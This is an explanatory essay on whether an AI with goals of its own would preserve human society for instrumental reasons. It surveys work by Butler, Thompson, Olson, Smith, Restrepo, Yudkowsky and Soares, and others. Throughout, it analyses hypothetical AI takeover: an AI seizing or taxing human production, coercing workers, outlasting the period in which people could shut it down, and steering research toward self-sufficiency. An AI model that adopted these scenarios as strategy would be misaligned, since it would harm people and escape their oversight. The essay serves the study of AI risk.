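# Would an AI with its own goals benefit from keeping human society working?

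## The argument and the objection

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those people intended it to have. Much AI safety research concerns how such a system would treat people once it became very capable. A common prediction is that it would push them aside or kill them, because they own things it could use and might try to switch it off. Some writers start from the same assumptions but conclude that even an AI that cared nothing for people might have a reason to keep their society working. An AI needs chips and electricity, which depend on mines, factories and repair crews, and people staff nearly all of these today. Critics answer that this reason would last only as long as the AI needed people, and that it could need them and still treat them badly, as many farmers do with hens.

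On this view society has only instrumental value to the AI, meaning that the AI values it solely as a means to some goal. The word "misaligned" covers a wide range of cases. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses an extreme definition, in which a misaligned AI gives human welfare a weight of exactly zero. The extreme case is the useful test because an AI that cared about people even a little would have a second reason to spare them, and nobody could say how much their usefulness had contributed to the decision.

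### Why most goals call for resources

Thompson's imagined AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It needs metal to make them, so it acquires what economists call a derived demand for zinc, which it values only as a means to that goal. If its goal were to produce mathematical proofs, it would need processors and power instead. Whatever its goal, it also has to stay in operation to pursue it. The general claim, called instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set it out in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. It applies most clearly to open-ended goals, where there is always more to do. An AI that only has to fetch one cup of coffee can finish quite soon and then need nothing more.

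How much this predicts is disputed. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) imagines an agent that makes a series of choices in a decision tree, with final goals drawn at random so that no outcome is favored in advance. An intermediate goal is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney finds that power is convergent in this sense, and resources are one form of power. He also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every pair of options. In many situations an observer still has to know the agent's final goals to predict what it will do, though prediction gets easier when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

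Thorstad is more sceptical. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Resources can be useful to many agents without those agents pursuing them, let alone pursuing them to the point of disempowering humanity. This is a serious problem for people who predict catastrophe, but a much smaller one for the argument about keeping society going, which depends only on the modest claim that resources are useful. Thompson's version also assumes that the AI lacks the values that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank.

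### What a functioning society supplies

In a functioning society, people keep producing, trading, repairing and enforcing rules together on a large scale. One benefit is division of labour. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate about how soon machines could manage alone, between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Lee lists jobs that people do now, such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and squeezing through crawl spaces to connect it. These jobs are also scattered, so if an input comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra expects machines to take over this work much sooner than Lee does, but even she guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

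Fans, disks and capacitors wear out in every data centre, and each spare part comes from a factory that relies on other factories. Investors funded those factories because they expected suppliers and customers to keep their agreements, and courts to step in if they did not. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that AIs with unwelcome goals could do well inside this system. With legal rights, they could take jobs and trade their labour for property, and both they and humans would gain from scale and specialisation.

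Some know-how has also never been written down. Lee thinks it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings that prevent a particular fault in one machine.

A strong enough AI could seize a power station or a warehouse of zinc but, in Thompson's words, it "cannot steal that which does not yet exist", such as next year's zinc. It also can't confiscate an engineer's knowledge as it would a machine, since the engineer can work slowly or keep quiet about a fault. Much of the output also depends on what people expect of one another. Mine owners ship ore because they expect payment, and miners turn up because their wages will buy food that someone else has grown. Taking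 over the mine does not reproduce these expectations. Cotra, however, doubts that know-how will protect people for long. Companies have a commercial reason to train AI on this kind of skill, and a sufficiently capable system might do the job badly at first and then learn by trial and error.

### From Butler's letter to the forums

The idea is older than computers. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler, later the author of the novel *Erewhon*, had signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, and predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought this might turn out rather well. People look after their animals because they depend on them, and he thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly" for the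 same reason. Machines would need people to feed, repair and bury them, and to build their young. If mankind died out, he argued, machines would be as badly off as Britain would be if all its animals died and its foreign trade stopped.

Butler also saw the argument's limit. Machines were entirely dependent on people only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", and he noticed that people had every interest in developing them. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. His letter therefore contained both the argument and the main objection to it. It also gave critics another objection through the livestock comparison, in which he counted meat-eating as a net gain in happiness for the animals.

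*You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* makes a modern version of the argument. It was entered for a prize for essays on AI risk offered by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. Its author had supported data-centre hardware at Google and concluded that most people underestimate how often machines break. The essay argues that killing everyone suddenly would destroy the supply networks that keep an AI's hardware running, whereas people repair and copy themselves using abundant materials. It adds that people might be worth keeping as a hedge, because things that would destroy an AI might spare them. The prize's organisers had put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent, given that someone builds human-level AI by 2070. The essay proposes 5 per cent, even though its author thinks the technical problem of alignment is unsolvable.

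The essay includes AI researcher Richard Ngo's reply to an earlier version. Ngo thought it was a good argument against "suddenly killing humans" but not against "gradually automating away all humans". The author accepts that gradual replacement may well happen and hopes it would produce a hybrid of human and machine over a century or so. Commenters asked why an AI would bother making better people when it could make robots.

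### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the argument is this:

1. The AI's goal requires inputs such as chips, power, materials and labour.
2. A functioning society is the cheapest source of those inputs.
3. Harming that society reduces what it supplies.
4. The AI gives weight to later supply as well as to what it can get now.

If all four hold, the AI does better by leaving society in working order than by wrecking it.

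"Cheapest" in premise 2 has to include danger as well as price. One commenter on the prize essay argued that a rogue AI would worry most about people discovering it or building a rival, and far less about the expense of running its own mines. On the other hand, people might still be the cheaper source of some work even if machines could outdo them at every task, because of what economists call comparative advantage.

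Premises 3 and 4 seem more likely to hold for a single AI than for many. The economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, open with Butler's sentence and accept it only with conditions. If a healthy society benefits every AI alike, an AI that helps people uses up its own resources while its competitors share the benefit. So all the AIs can depend on people even if no single AI would be better off for treating people well.

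Ngo raises the horizon objection against premise 2, and Butler raised an early version of it. The objection is that people may be the most efficient source of what an AI needs today, but they will not remain so. An AI's horizon is how long it expects human cooperation to remain useful to it. The horizon ends at the latest when AI becomes self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machinery could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every person died.

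Impatience, which would be a failure of premise 4, is easy to confuse with a short horizon. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much a gain one period from now is worth relative to the same gain now. Suppose that people supply an AI with 10 units of inputs a year, and that the AI could at any time seize a stock worth 50 units, after which production stops. If its discount factor is 0.9 and it waits a year, it gets 10 units now and can still seize the stock later, which is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 today. The total is 55, more than 50, so it waits, and a year later it faces the same choice and waits again. A less patient AI with a discount factor of 0.7 would get only 10 + 35 = 45 by waiting, so it would seize the stock at once.

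Now let robots improve until human cooperation adds only 2 units a year to what machines could supply alone. The patient AI gets 2 + 45 = 47 by waiting, and it seizes the stock too, though it is exactly as patient as before. In this example the AI waits only while

yearly human contribution > (1 − discount factor) × value of the stock.

More patience lowers the bar. Once the contribution falls to zero, no discount factor below 1 is enough.

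The horizon could also end before the robots are ready. Another commenter on the prize essay argued that an AI would only need its hardware to last through the gap. It could keep spare drives switched off and store extra copies of its data, perhaps for a decade, and the silicon chips, the hardest parts to make, are among the last to fail. The AI might even shorten the wait by nudging people towards robotics research. The forum post *The Rational King* guesses that a related window, in which people can still shut down an AI, would last weeks to months. Lee's median estimate for self-sufficiency is 50 years. With estimates this far apart, it is unclear how much the objection matters in practice.

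### What usefulness might protect

Some harms reduce supply much more than others, so premise 3 can give the AI a reason to avoid one harm but not another. The premise supports human survival most easily, because the AI has a reason not to kill everyone if doing so would cut off the inputs. People might also survive for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another forum post, describes a future in which AIs care about humanity just enough to use the few resources needed to keep it alive, but people never regain power.

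If an AI needed only a small human workforce, almost everybody would be much worse off, because the AI would have no economic reason to keep the other eight billion people alive. Cotra and Lee discuss an AI population that relies on a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee thinks the real number would be in the tens of millions. Cotra worries that once the number shrinks to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

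An AI might instead need a large human population and force people to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People have no cheaper way to get eggs than from hens, so they built factory farms. Breeders then changed the birds, and some modern chickens grow too heavy in the breast to walk. The forum post *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* offers farm animals as a hopeful example of symbiosis, but a commenter replied that an AI might breed people clever enough to repair it and too dull to resist. Law would not necessarily protect people. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours, much as people who respect each other's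 property don't consider it theft to take eggs from their own hens.

The argument that an AI would keep civilisation free and prosperous needs the strongest form of premise 3, that freedom and prosperity themselves increase what people supply by more than the AI loses by allowing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is almost never true, whatever the AI's goal. They are probably right about the kind of AI they have in mind, which can rearrange matter more or less as it likes. An AI that still depended on chip engineers would be in a different position from the egg farmer, because it would need the engineers to volunteer what they know. How much output it would lose by coercing them is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a chip plant and a mine.

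## Comparative advantage and its limits

An AI that outdoes people at every job could still gain from trading with them, according to the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. The forum post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* cites Ricardo's example, in which England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs only 170. Both countries end up with more if they specialise and trade. The gains depend on how much other work each side gives up to do a task, and neither side can be worse on that measure at every task.

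### Designs and repairs

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 designs or 50 repairs, while a person can make 1 design or 5 repairs.

| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Cost of one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 100 ÷ 50 = 2 designs |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 designs |

Suppose an AI does repairs ten times faster than a person. In the time each repair takes them, the AI could produce 2 designs and the person only 0.2. Both gain if the person does repairs for the AI in exchange for between 0.2 and 2 designs each.

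If the AI gives the person 1 design for each repair, the person can spend an hour on 5 repairs and receive 5 designs, instead of the 1 they could have produced in that hour. The AI gives up 5 designs but saves the six minutes it would have spent on those repairs. It can make 10 designs in that time, for a net gain of 5.

The AI's speed does not remove the gains from trade, because an hour it spends on repairs is still an hour not spent on designs. If it became ten times faster at both tasks, it would still give up 2 designs for each repair, so the range of prices would stay the same. A change in the ratio between its two speeds could end the trade. If the AI could do 500 repairs an hour but still only 100 designs, it would give up 0.2 designs for each repair, the same as the person, and neither would gain from trading.

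The trade matters less to a faster AI. An hour of human repairs saves the AI at most 10 designs, which is a tenth of the original AI's hourly output and a hundredth of the faster one's.

### What it takes to keep the person alive

The example has so far left out the food, land and energy that people need to live. An AI might be able to use these to run another copy of itself. At a price of 1 design per repair, the AI gains 5 designs from each hour the person works, and a machine makes 5 designs in three minutes. So if the resources that support an hour of human work could run a machine for more than three minutes, the AI would do better to take them than to trade. Even if the person worked for nothing, the break-even time would rise only to six minutes. For the AI that is ten times faster and needs no more resources to run, the break-even times are 18 and 36 seconds. Being better at both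 tasks therefore greatly affects whether the AI would rather have the person's resources, even though it doesn't affect the terms of trade.

Another forum post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, gives a similar example measured in energy. A person can make a hamburger or a cat video for 10,000 joules, while the AI can make a hamburger for 5 joules or a video for 20. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could make 500 videos with the person's 10,000 joules. The post estimates that an AI expecting a single day of trade would try to seize that energy even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. This estimate omits the trade the AI would forfeit by trying. Including it raises the break-even chance to about 1 in 1,000, which still gives the person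 little protection.

Ricardo's theorem compares trading with being left alone, so it applies only if neither side can take what it wants by force. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a hypothetical dictator of England who conquers Portugal. The dictator would still assign work by comparative advantage, even to forced labourers, giving each worker the task that sacrifices the least other output. But whether the Portuguese did well would depend entirely on what the dictator wanted.

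Trading also has to take little of the AI's time. If explaining the job, checking the repairs and redoing the bad ones took more than three minutes of the AI's time for each hour the person worked, hiring the person in exchange for 1 design would reduce the AI's output.

The theorem also takes the two trading partners as given. Ricardo's England could not turn Portugal into a more productive country, but an AI might convert a farm into a data centre. It is less clear how easily it could do so, because land and electricity are not much use to an AI without chips, and taking over a farm would not supply them.

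### Smith's case for lasting human work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. His reason is that AI runs on computing power, or compute, which will always be finite, while human labour does not use any.

In Smith's example, a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute would produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment wastes $1,000, and the human doctor gets the job despite producing a fifth as much value. The doctor's pay might even rise, since Smith suggests that patients would readily spend $2,000 on an appointment if AI made society rich enough.

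Readers told Smith that compute would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. He replied that greater abundance also makes society richer, which raises demand for the most valuable uses of AI and makes it more wasteful to use compute for anything else. This holds only if the compute is fully occupied. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a model of prices when AI makes production very cheap, shows that a fixed stock of compute earns its owners a premium only while there is more work waiting than the machines can do. An AI that had already made every design anyone wanted could do repairs without giving up any design work. But a misaligned AI with an open-ended goal would never run out of work, so Smith's premise that compute is fully occupied may fit such an AI better than an ordinary market.

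Smith makes an exception for energy, because people need it too. If energy were easy to turn into more compute, AI's owners might bid up its price until people could not afford fuel or food. He compares this to agribusiness, which uses most of the water in the Colorado River and sometimes leaves nearby households short, and to cash crops, which historians think worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He doubts this would happen with AI, partly because governments would probably limit or tax its use of energy. He also notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years while energy prices have hardly changed, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of compute.

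Smith reposted the essay two years later and stressed that he had said only that human work could last, not that it was certain to. He also recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

The bigger problem with applying Smith's argument to a misaligned AI is that he assumes, as he acknowledges, that people own the AI and receive its profits. His patients can pay $2,000 because AI has made them rich. If the AI kept the proceeds, demand for human work would have to come from the AI itself. It might still want repairs, but it would have no use for haircuts or doctor's appointments except to keep its workers able to work.

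*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who expects comparative advantage to keep people relevant in the short term. In the long run, he thinks AI will be so effective and cheap that the argument will no longer apply. As Smith says, cheap AI cannot strictly abolish comparative advantage, but it can make the resulting wage very small, which may be all Amodei means.

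### Horses, sunlight and better tools

Yudkowsky discussed the same theory in 2024, in reply to people who expected superintelligent AIs to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77. He argued that a billionaire does not give strangers $77 just because he can afford to. Trade would not help people either, unless they had something to sell that the AI could not get more cheaply elsewhere. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes his further point that nothing in Ricardo's law implies Earth could use $77 of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could, which seems unlikely in any case.

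His main comparison is with horses, which were sent to glue factories once cars arrived, regardless of comparative advantage. The post agrees with him about superintelligence but objects that horses are a poor test of the theorem. Horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out, so the theorem did not apply to them.

Smith also discusses horses, and his explanation is more specific. Their feed was getting cheaper, but city land for stables and human time to look after the horses became scarce, and motor vehicles made better use of both. Smith and Yudkowsky therefore both think that a partner is in danger when its upkeep takes resources that a better machine could use. They disagree about whether people will be in that position. Smith imagines that governments will still function and chips will remain hard to make, while Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could surround the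 Sun with collectors and would hardly be held back by the difficulty of building a chip factory.

He and Soares give a broader version of the objection in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of their book's online supplement. They argue that an AI would keep people for their usefulness only if people were the best available way to satisfy one of its preferences. In chess, a human-AI team beats a human but loses to an AI playing alone, and doctors who use AI often diagnose worse than the AI does without them. Yudkowsky and Soares also reply to some people's hope that human minds would at least add variety, arguing that a superintelligence could design minds that differ from one another far more than people do and take much less energy to run.

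The essay that discusses factory farms also gives the example of an AI that cares about symmetry. Humans would provide some, since their bodies are fairly symmetrical and they make a lot of car wheels, but the AI could get more by rearranging the atoms. Even an animal that is currently the best tool for its job could be replaced. Cattle farming uses a great deal of farmland, for example, and several start-ups are trying to make beef without cows.

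Comparative advantage does not require people to be the best tool for a job. The person in the worked example is much worse at repairs than the AI and still gets the work. Chess is also a special case, because a weak partner's suggestions can spoil a strong player's game, whereas someone mending a pipe in another town does not interfere with the AI's work. The objection becomes much stronger when the AI can turn people's food, land and energy into machinery, because supporting a person would then have to be the best use of those resources. An AI that is short of chips and has no robot factories does not yet have that choice.

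### Wages once machines can do all work

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do any human job with some finite amount of compute. He assumes that the stock of compute keeps growing. He uses the term "bottleneck work" for work that has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, such as producing energy and food. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, can stay at the same level without limiting growth.

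Restrepo finds that machines eventually do bottleneck work of every kind, though people may do some of it alongside them. The number of people is roughly fixed, so if they did all the repairs while the AI produced ever more designs, the economy would soon be short of repairs. The AI therefore has to do some repairs as well. Ricardo's theory allows for this, although it seems to imply that people and machines would specialise. When one partner is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price.

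In the worked example, a repair then sells for 2 designs, and a person earns 10 designs an hour. Restrepo's general rule for this kind of work is

wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker.

The most the worker could hope to be paid is what it would cost the AI to do the repairs itself. At that wage, the AI gains nothing from the trade, so a decent wage does not show that the AI has much reason to keep the worker.

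If all work is bottleneck work, long-run output is proportional to machine compute plus the compute that would be needed to do people's work. The human part stops growing, so its share of the total shrinks towards zero as machine compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, and about 10^21 for all the world's computers in 2023. Even on the lowest brain estimate, eight billion people had thousands of times the capacity of those computers. He also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. Ten billion brains would equal one part in 10^26 of that, using the highest brain estimate.

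The same fraction measures an AI's dependence on humans, meaning the share of its output it would lose without their cooperation. Restrepo's title refers to this. He writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy nobody would miss them. This would be true even though their work would still earn a positive wage.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the way there. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over from the simple end. As long as plenty of tasks remain that only people can do, labour is scarce and a worker earns more than a unit of capital, a category that includes machines. Eventually there are more than enough people for the remaining tasks. Some of them then have to compete with machines, and the wage for everyone falls to the return on capital. This happens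 when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

capital ÷ (capital + labour).

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In Korinek and Suh's example with these proportions, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent.

Smith cites this model and says wages collapse abruptly at the end, when machines take over the last task, but in the simulations they can collapse sooner. If machines learn to do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks but leave a long tail of work that only people can do. Wages collapse there too, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough new capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

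Restrepo seems more optimistic. He proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as they were before it, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. This is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages fall from a peak at partial automation to the level they would have with no automation at all, given the same general level of technology. That is little comfort to people alive now, whose wages have already risen part of the way to the peak. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks.

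Restrepo's guarantee also fails if the workers in the separate zone need land or energy that the AGI economy wants. He expects the damage to be limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of both. Korinek and Suh are less hopeful about resources that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals. When they add to their model a fixed resource that receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always require people.

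### When the wage does not cover food

In the worked example, the person can earn at most 10 designs an hour, which the machine makes in six minutes. Suppose the resources that sustain an hour of human work could run the machine for ten minutes. The machine's owner would pay up to about 17 designs for those resources, and the person could not match the offer. So the six-minute limit applies even when everybody respects property. The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs and can find work, but cannot live on what it pays.

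Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) models an economy in which output depends on labour, capital and land, and AI workers count as labour. Investment can add workers and equipment but not land, so each new worker contributes less than the one before. If land accounts for a tenth of income, doubling both labour and capital lowers the wage by about 7 per cent. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would halve the wage unless technology improved.

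Something similar kept most people poor before the Industrial Revolution. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes how population grew until an extra worker produced barely enough to live on. Industry then made labour the scarce input, and output in the advanced countries rose about twentyfold. In the older economy, hunger set a floor on wages, because when they fell too low, people died and labour became scarcer. Barnett points out that AI workers would remove that floor, since they could keep working at any wage that paid for their energy. If they needed less energy than a human body for the same work, the wage could settle below the cost of a person's food.

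Barnett thinks new technology could outpace this effect for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. The mechanism is sound if land or energy becomes the limit, but these figures are guesses about how soon that would happen.

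Comparative advantage is a theory of who should do which task, so it cannot settle the matter. Charles Dillon makes this point in *On comparative advantage and AGI* and notes that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, even though each of them has a comparative advantage in something. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the theory leaves open how many jobs there would be.

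People whose wages fell below subsistence would not necessarily starve. Barnett notes that they could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Restrepo calculates that wages and the returns on land and other scarce resources would together be higher than before AGI, even without any income from compute. He assumes that people own those resources. A landowner whose labour was nearly worthless could be very well off. If an AI gave no weight to human welfare, though, the landowner would stay well off only as long as something kept the AI from taking the land.

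## Models in which a self-interested AI spares human production

An AI strong enough to take a farmer's land might still leave the farmer alone if it expected to get more from future harvests. Economists first worked out this idea to explain why dictators, who can also take what they like, often leave their subjects with something.

### Bandits who settle down

In 1920s China, warlords imposed heavy taxes on the people they had conquered and kept much of the money. Yet most people ruled by one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) argues that roving bandits take what they find and leave, so people have little reason to produce anything that could be stolen. A bandit who stays and keeps other thieves out can rob the same people every year. He gets more in total by taking only part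 of what they produce, because they then have a reason to produce more.

Suppose a village would produce 100 sacks of grain if nobody taxed it, and one sack less for each percentage point of tax. At a tax of 10 per cent, it produces 90 sacks and the ruler gets 9. At 50 per cent, it produces 50 and the ruler gets 25. At 90 per cent, it produces 10 and the ruler gets 9 again. The ruler does best at 50 per cent, which leaves the villagers with 25 sacks. That is much better than nothing, but Olson's ruler stops raising taxes only when a further increase would bring in less.

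Olson calls the ruler's stake in what the subjects produce an encompassing interest. It also gives the ruler a reason to prevent murder and build roads, up to a point. A ruler who takes a third of all income gets a third of the benefit of a road, so he spends another dollar on roads only if it adds at least three dollars to the country's income. Olson compares this ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

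A ruler who expects to lose power soon has more reason to confiscate property instead of taxing it. If a workshop is worth 100 and yields 20 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last four years gains by confiscating it, while one who expects to last ten years does not. Olson says a ruler with no reason to care about future output becomes a roving bandit again.

The economist Tyler Cowen was not fully convinced, objecting in a 2006 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Are stationary bandits better?*, that Olson treats rulers as something like profit-maximisers. He doubted that Stalin and Mao fitted that description. The objection may be weaker for an AI with a single open-ended goal, which could resemble Olson's ruler more closely than any human dictator has.

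### Punishment and escape

Thompson applies Olson's idea to a misaligned AI that wants zinc, in four games that each give people fewer protections than the last. Marginal Revolution recommended the first version of his paper in a 2025 post, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, and presented it as a contribution to a literature that still needed building.

In the first game, a government can still punish the AI, for example by fining it, capping its electricity and compute or cutting off its internet access. The AI chooses whether to buy zinc or steal it, and people then choose whether to punish a theft. Thompson solves the game by working backwards from people's choice. If they would lose 4 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, and 10 by letting the theft go, they will punish. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 by punishing, they will let the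 theft go, so the AI steals.

People might therefore tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much. An AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. A government that saw the pattern would have a reason to punish an early theft even at a loss, but Thompson's one-round game leaves this out.

In the second game no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the areas nearby. After a theft, people can move part of their production to a rival's area. The AI can instead "skim", taking little enough that people prefer to stay. A patient AI skims, because otherwise it would lose most of their later production. Thompson describes a "market for theft" in which the AIs compete by taking less.

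This depends on the rival taking less than the local AI would. Thompson suggests that the rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. If the AIs colluded, people would have nowhere better to go, and he treats that as a different case. The production also has to be movable, as a programmer's work is but a zinc mine's is not.

### A single ruler

The third game has only one AI, and people have no choices to make, so they can neither punish it nor leave. Each year the AI can trade with them, seize everything or tax them. Trading is never its best option, because it can get zinc by taxing people instead of paying them.

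Let S be what the AI gains in the year it seizes everything, T the tax it could collect every year, and s what it can take in each year after a seizure, when people have little reason to produce. Write δ for its discount factor. The tax is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Seizure is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore does at least as well by taxing when

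T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 100, T = 20 and s = 2, the threshold is 80/98, or about 0.82.

| | First year | Each later year | Total value if δ = 0.9 | Total value if δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 20 | 20 | 200 | 67 |
| Seize | 100 | 2 | 118 | 105 |

Taxing works like an investment. The AI gives up 80 in the first year and gets 18 more in every later year, an annual return of 22.5 per cent. It spares people's production if it considers that return high enough.

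Thompson expects a very powerful AI to be patient enough to spare human production. Unlike people, it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He also thinks it might accept limits on its own power, such as a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who felt safe would produce more. Olson is more doubtful about such promises. He argues that subjects never fully believe them, because no judge can overrule an absolute ruler and they know the ruler might become short-sighted later.

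### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last game, the AI has only one opportunity to take zinc, perhaps because many AIs have a weak claim to the same supply, so it has no future taxes to protect. This time people move first. If they mine a large surplus, the AI takes it. If they mine only enough for themselves, there is too little to be worth stealing, and an AI that wants more has to pay them before they mine it.

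The zinc arrives one period after the payment, so the AI still needs some patience. It pays if

discount factor ≥ value of ignoring people ÷ value of trading with them.

If trading is worth 20 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 15, the patience threshold is 0.75. A less patient AI leaves people alone, but they stay at subsistence because they are afraid to produce a surplus.

The game comes from *Trading with Bandits* (2007), in which the economist Peter Leeson used it to explain how villagers in nineteenth-century Africa traded with armed caravans that could have robbed them. The traders paid in goods such as alcohol and tobacco, which the villagers soon used up, so the traders could not take them back. An AI that paid people in machinery could take it back. Credit also worked much better for ivory and rubber that nobody had yet collected than for slaves, because the villagers were already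 there to be seized. Similarly, people cannot protect land, power stations or chips that an AI wants now by withholding next year's zinc.

Another difficulty is that Thompson changes how he ranks the outcomes between the third and fourth games. In the third, he assumes that trade is worth less to the AI than the scraps it could take after a seizure. In the fourth, he assumes that trade is worth more than robbing people who produce only for themselves. If he had kept the earlier ranking, the AI would never pay in advance. He justifies part of the change by arguing that energy and attention have better uses than stealing next to nothing. That is plausible, but it should apply to the third game too.

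Thompson describes the fourth game as the worst position for humanity, yet people whom the AI pays in advance receive the full value of trade, while those under the permanent ruler only lose from taxation. The people paid in advance do better mainly because Thompson assumes they can withhold production. If the permanent ruler's subjects could also withhold it, they might get better terms too.

### Three protections, or fewer

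Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, complete confiscation, requires that people cannot punish the AI, that they have no way out, and that the AI is impatient. He says that a strong enough ability to punish the AI, a good enough way out, or enough patience on the AI's part would each prevent it.

His second game does not quite support this. In that game, an impatient AI takes everything in the first year, even though people can leave. People then escape with whatever production they can move, which makes the disaster smaller but does not prevent it.

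The protections are also unlikely to fail independently. If the three were independent and each had a 50% chance of failing, all of them would fail one time in eight. But an AI strong enough to ignore every government may also be strong enough to defeat its rivals or stop people from leaving, which could leave patience as the only protection.

Thompson also treats humanity as one player. This assumption matters more when people protect themselves by punishing an AI than when they do so by holding back production. Olson argues that large groups rarely act together voluntarily, because in a society of a million people, each person who helps bears the full burden of their own effort but gets about a millionth of the benefit. To punish an AI, people would have to cooperate in this way or have a government that can organise them. They can hold back production without cooperating, since a miner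 who expects to lose any surplus already has a reason not to dig it.

### How patient AI systems are

Experiments on language models give some indirect evidence about patience. In *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests, 16 models chose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum later. Their choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8 per cent (GPT-5 mini) to 11.4 per cent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). An AI that treated its own gains in the same way would accept the 22.5 per cent return in the worked example and tax people.

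The result depends on how much the AI could seize. If S were 200, with the tax and the later takings unchanged, the return from sparing people would be only 10 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with discount rates of 11.4 and 11.3 per cent, would then be too impatient to spare them. The AI models may also have been following ordinary financial advice, which is sensible when choosing for a user but may not reflect how an AI would pursue its own goal.

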